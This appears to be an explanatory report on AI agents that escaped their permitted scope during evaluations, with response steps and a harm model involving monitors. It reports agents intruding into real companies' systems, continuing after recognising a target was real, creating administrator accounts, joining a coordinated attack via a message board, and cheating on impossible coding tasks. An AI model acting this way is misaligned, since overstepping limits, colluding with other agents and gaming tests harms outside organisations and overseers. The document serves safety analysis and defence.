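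Anthropic stopped its tests on much weaker evidence. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the models had internet access. The models were told they had none. Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day because some transcripts suggested that the models did have access, and it identified all three incidents the next day.

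The earliest intrusion had therefore gone unnoticed for about three months, although Anthropic found it within two days once it looked. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. Random checks would probably have failed, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. Reading 1,000 random transcripts would have given a reviewer about a 4% chance of seeing one. For a fault this rare, a program has to search every record for a specific sign, such as contact with an outside address.

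OpenAI also found the Medicare case while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face incident. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent's task was to find information online about public spending on medicines. The agent viewed non-public statistics and internal file names, but no personal data. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the intrusion.

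OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the government, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", and sent the notice to a publicly listed email address. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so the number of known cases may grow. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays in Canberra, so the government may have been slow as well.

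### The order of response

The mail-order company should write down its response before it needs one. For the refund error, the steps would be:

1. Stop new payments. The company should do this at the payment service, because the agent might ignore or lose an instruction to stop. Whoever is on call needs the authority to do it without asking a manager.

2. Revoke the payment key and any other credential the agent could have used. The company also has to look for access that the agent created itself. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made.

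3. Preserve the records before anyone restarts or rebuilds anything. A restart can erase temporary files and the agent's recent context. OpenAI saved the storage of its shared service on 5 July before rebuilding it, which also cleared the message board.

4. Find every place the error has reached. For a $4,000 refund, these include the accounts, the confirmation email and the fraud team's list of closed accounts. The search should also cover other copies of the agent. OpenAI had reported by 23 July that everything running on the responsible family of models was shut down, but on 29 July it shut down another version that it had since found.

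5. Repair the damage, then fix the cause and test the fix before switching the agent back on. The agent that made the error shouldn't do the repairs. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make its first mistake worse by taking further actions based on it.

6. Tell everyone affected. An overpaid customer needs to know the correct amount, how to return the rest, and that the company doesn't suspect them of fraud.

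The company can start the last step before it finishes the first five. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July while it was still containing the agents. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found, which helped both companies realise they were investigating the same incident. Early notice can therefore speed up the investigation as well as help those affected protect themselves.

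### When stopping does harm

Suppose the company cuts off the refund agent after it sends a $40 payment but before the bookkeeping program records it. The customer asks about the refund, a clerk finds no record of it, and the company pays again. To avoid this, the harness should stop accepting new requests but let the bookkeeping program finish recording payments already sent. A person can then check any unfinished cases against the payment service's records. If an attacker may be directing the agent, the company should cut it off at once and sort out the unfinished work later.

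Stopping also delays customers who are owed money. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, a one-hour pause holds up about 83 refunds, while a real cents error costs about $1,650 an hour. If p is the probability that the alert is real and c is the cost of delaying one customer for an hour, the pause is worthwhile when:

> p × $1,650 > 83 × c

Even if only one such alert in ten is real, the company should pause unless the delay costs more than about $2 per customer. If the company works this out in advance, the person on call doesn't have to judge it at night. Once the company knows that only refunds above $200 are wrong, it can hold those and release the rest.

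### What 22 incidents have in common

Bouke collected 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent exceeded its permitted scope or tried to, including the three cases above. In 19 of them, the environment had an open network connection although it was meant to be isolated. In 20, the agent's action had an effect outside the permitted scope. According to the reports, the agent continued instead of stopping or asking for help in 13 incidents. For five others, the reports contain no information about stopping.

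Like any catalogue of incidents, this one can't show how often an open connection leads to harm. The count of 19 is also high partly by definition, because an agent in a test environment can hardly reach a real company without a connection. Bouke's category may also be too broad. It includes the Medicare case, but that agent's task was to find information online, so it presumably needed internet access. The missing safeguard was probably a limit on what it could do with that access.

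We can also learn little about ordinary companies from this set, because twenty-one of the incidents happened in tests or training. The only one from a live deployment was the deletion of a production database in July 2025, which didn't involve an open connection. A refund agent has to be connected to the payment service, so the equivalent question for its builder is what the connection allows.

In this set, the same configuration error occurred at several organisations, and people who believed an environment was isolated were repeatedly wrong. Even without knowing the rate, a builder can test the isolation before every run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.

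### The configuration and the tendency to continue

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts partly support it. The models had instructions to break into a target, false information about where they were, and an open connection. Without the connection, none of the three intrusions could have happened.

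The models' choices still affected the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but continued each time. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents was harder to excuse, because many of them reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the message board during the main part of the attack, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in.

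Bouke's model combines the two causes. The chance that an attempt causes harm outside the agent's scope (e) is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope (a) times the chance that the environment lets it succeed (b):

> e = a × b

Halving either one halves e. They aren't fully independent, since an agent may try more when it finds more open doors. If the agent can't complete its task legitimately, it keeps trying until it causes such harm, gives up, or someone stops it. With g as the chance per attempt that it gives up and d as the chance that a monitor ends the run, and all the chances constant, the eventual probability of harm is:

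> P(harm) = e / (e + g + d)

If e and g are both 1% and no monitor can end the run, the probability is 50%. A monitor with an 8% chance of ending the run on each attempt reduces it to 10%. A monitor that only writes to a log leaves it at 50%, unless someone reads the log in time to stop the run. Limiting the agent to ten attempts would reduce the probability to about 9%, even without a monitor.

Real agents' chances probably change as they get stuck. In OpenAI's evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been hard rather than impossible, and agents may have spent longer on them, leaving more time to find the board. Still, it makes sense to remove impossible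 tasks and offer agents an acceptable way to give up.

Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, an experiment in which GPT-5 worked on coding tasks whose tests contradicted their instructions. When GPT-5 could flag a task for a person, its cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. However, the option to stop has to work. In one of the 22 incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

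Newer models may continue less often. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulation of one of its incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than the model originally involved, though still at rates Anthropic called concerning. They took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

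The software around the model also affects how it behaves. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. When it ran its production review system on transcripts from the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran both tests after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Still, the results suggest it already had safeguards that could have shortened the incident but had not used them in the test environment.
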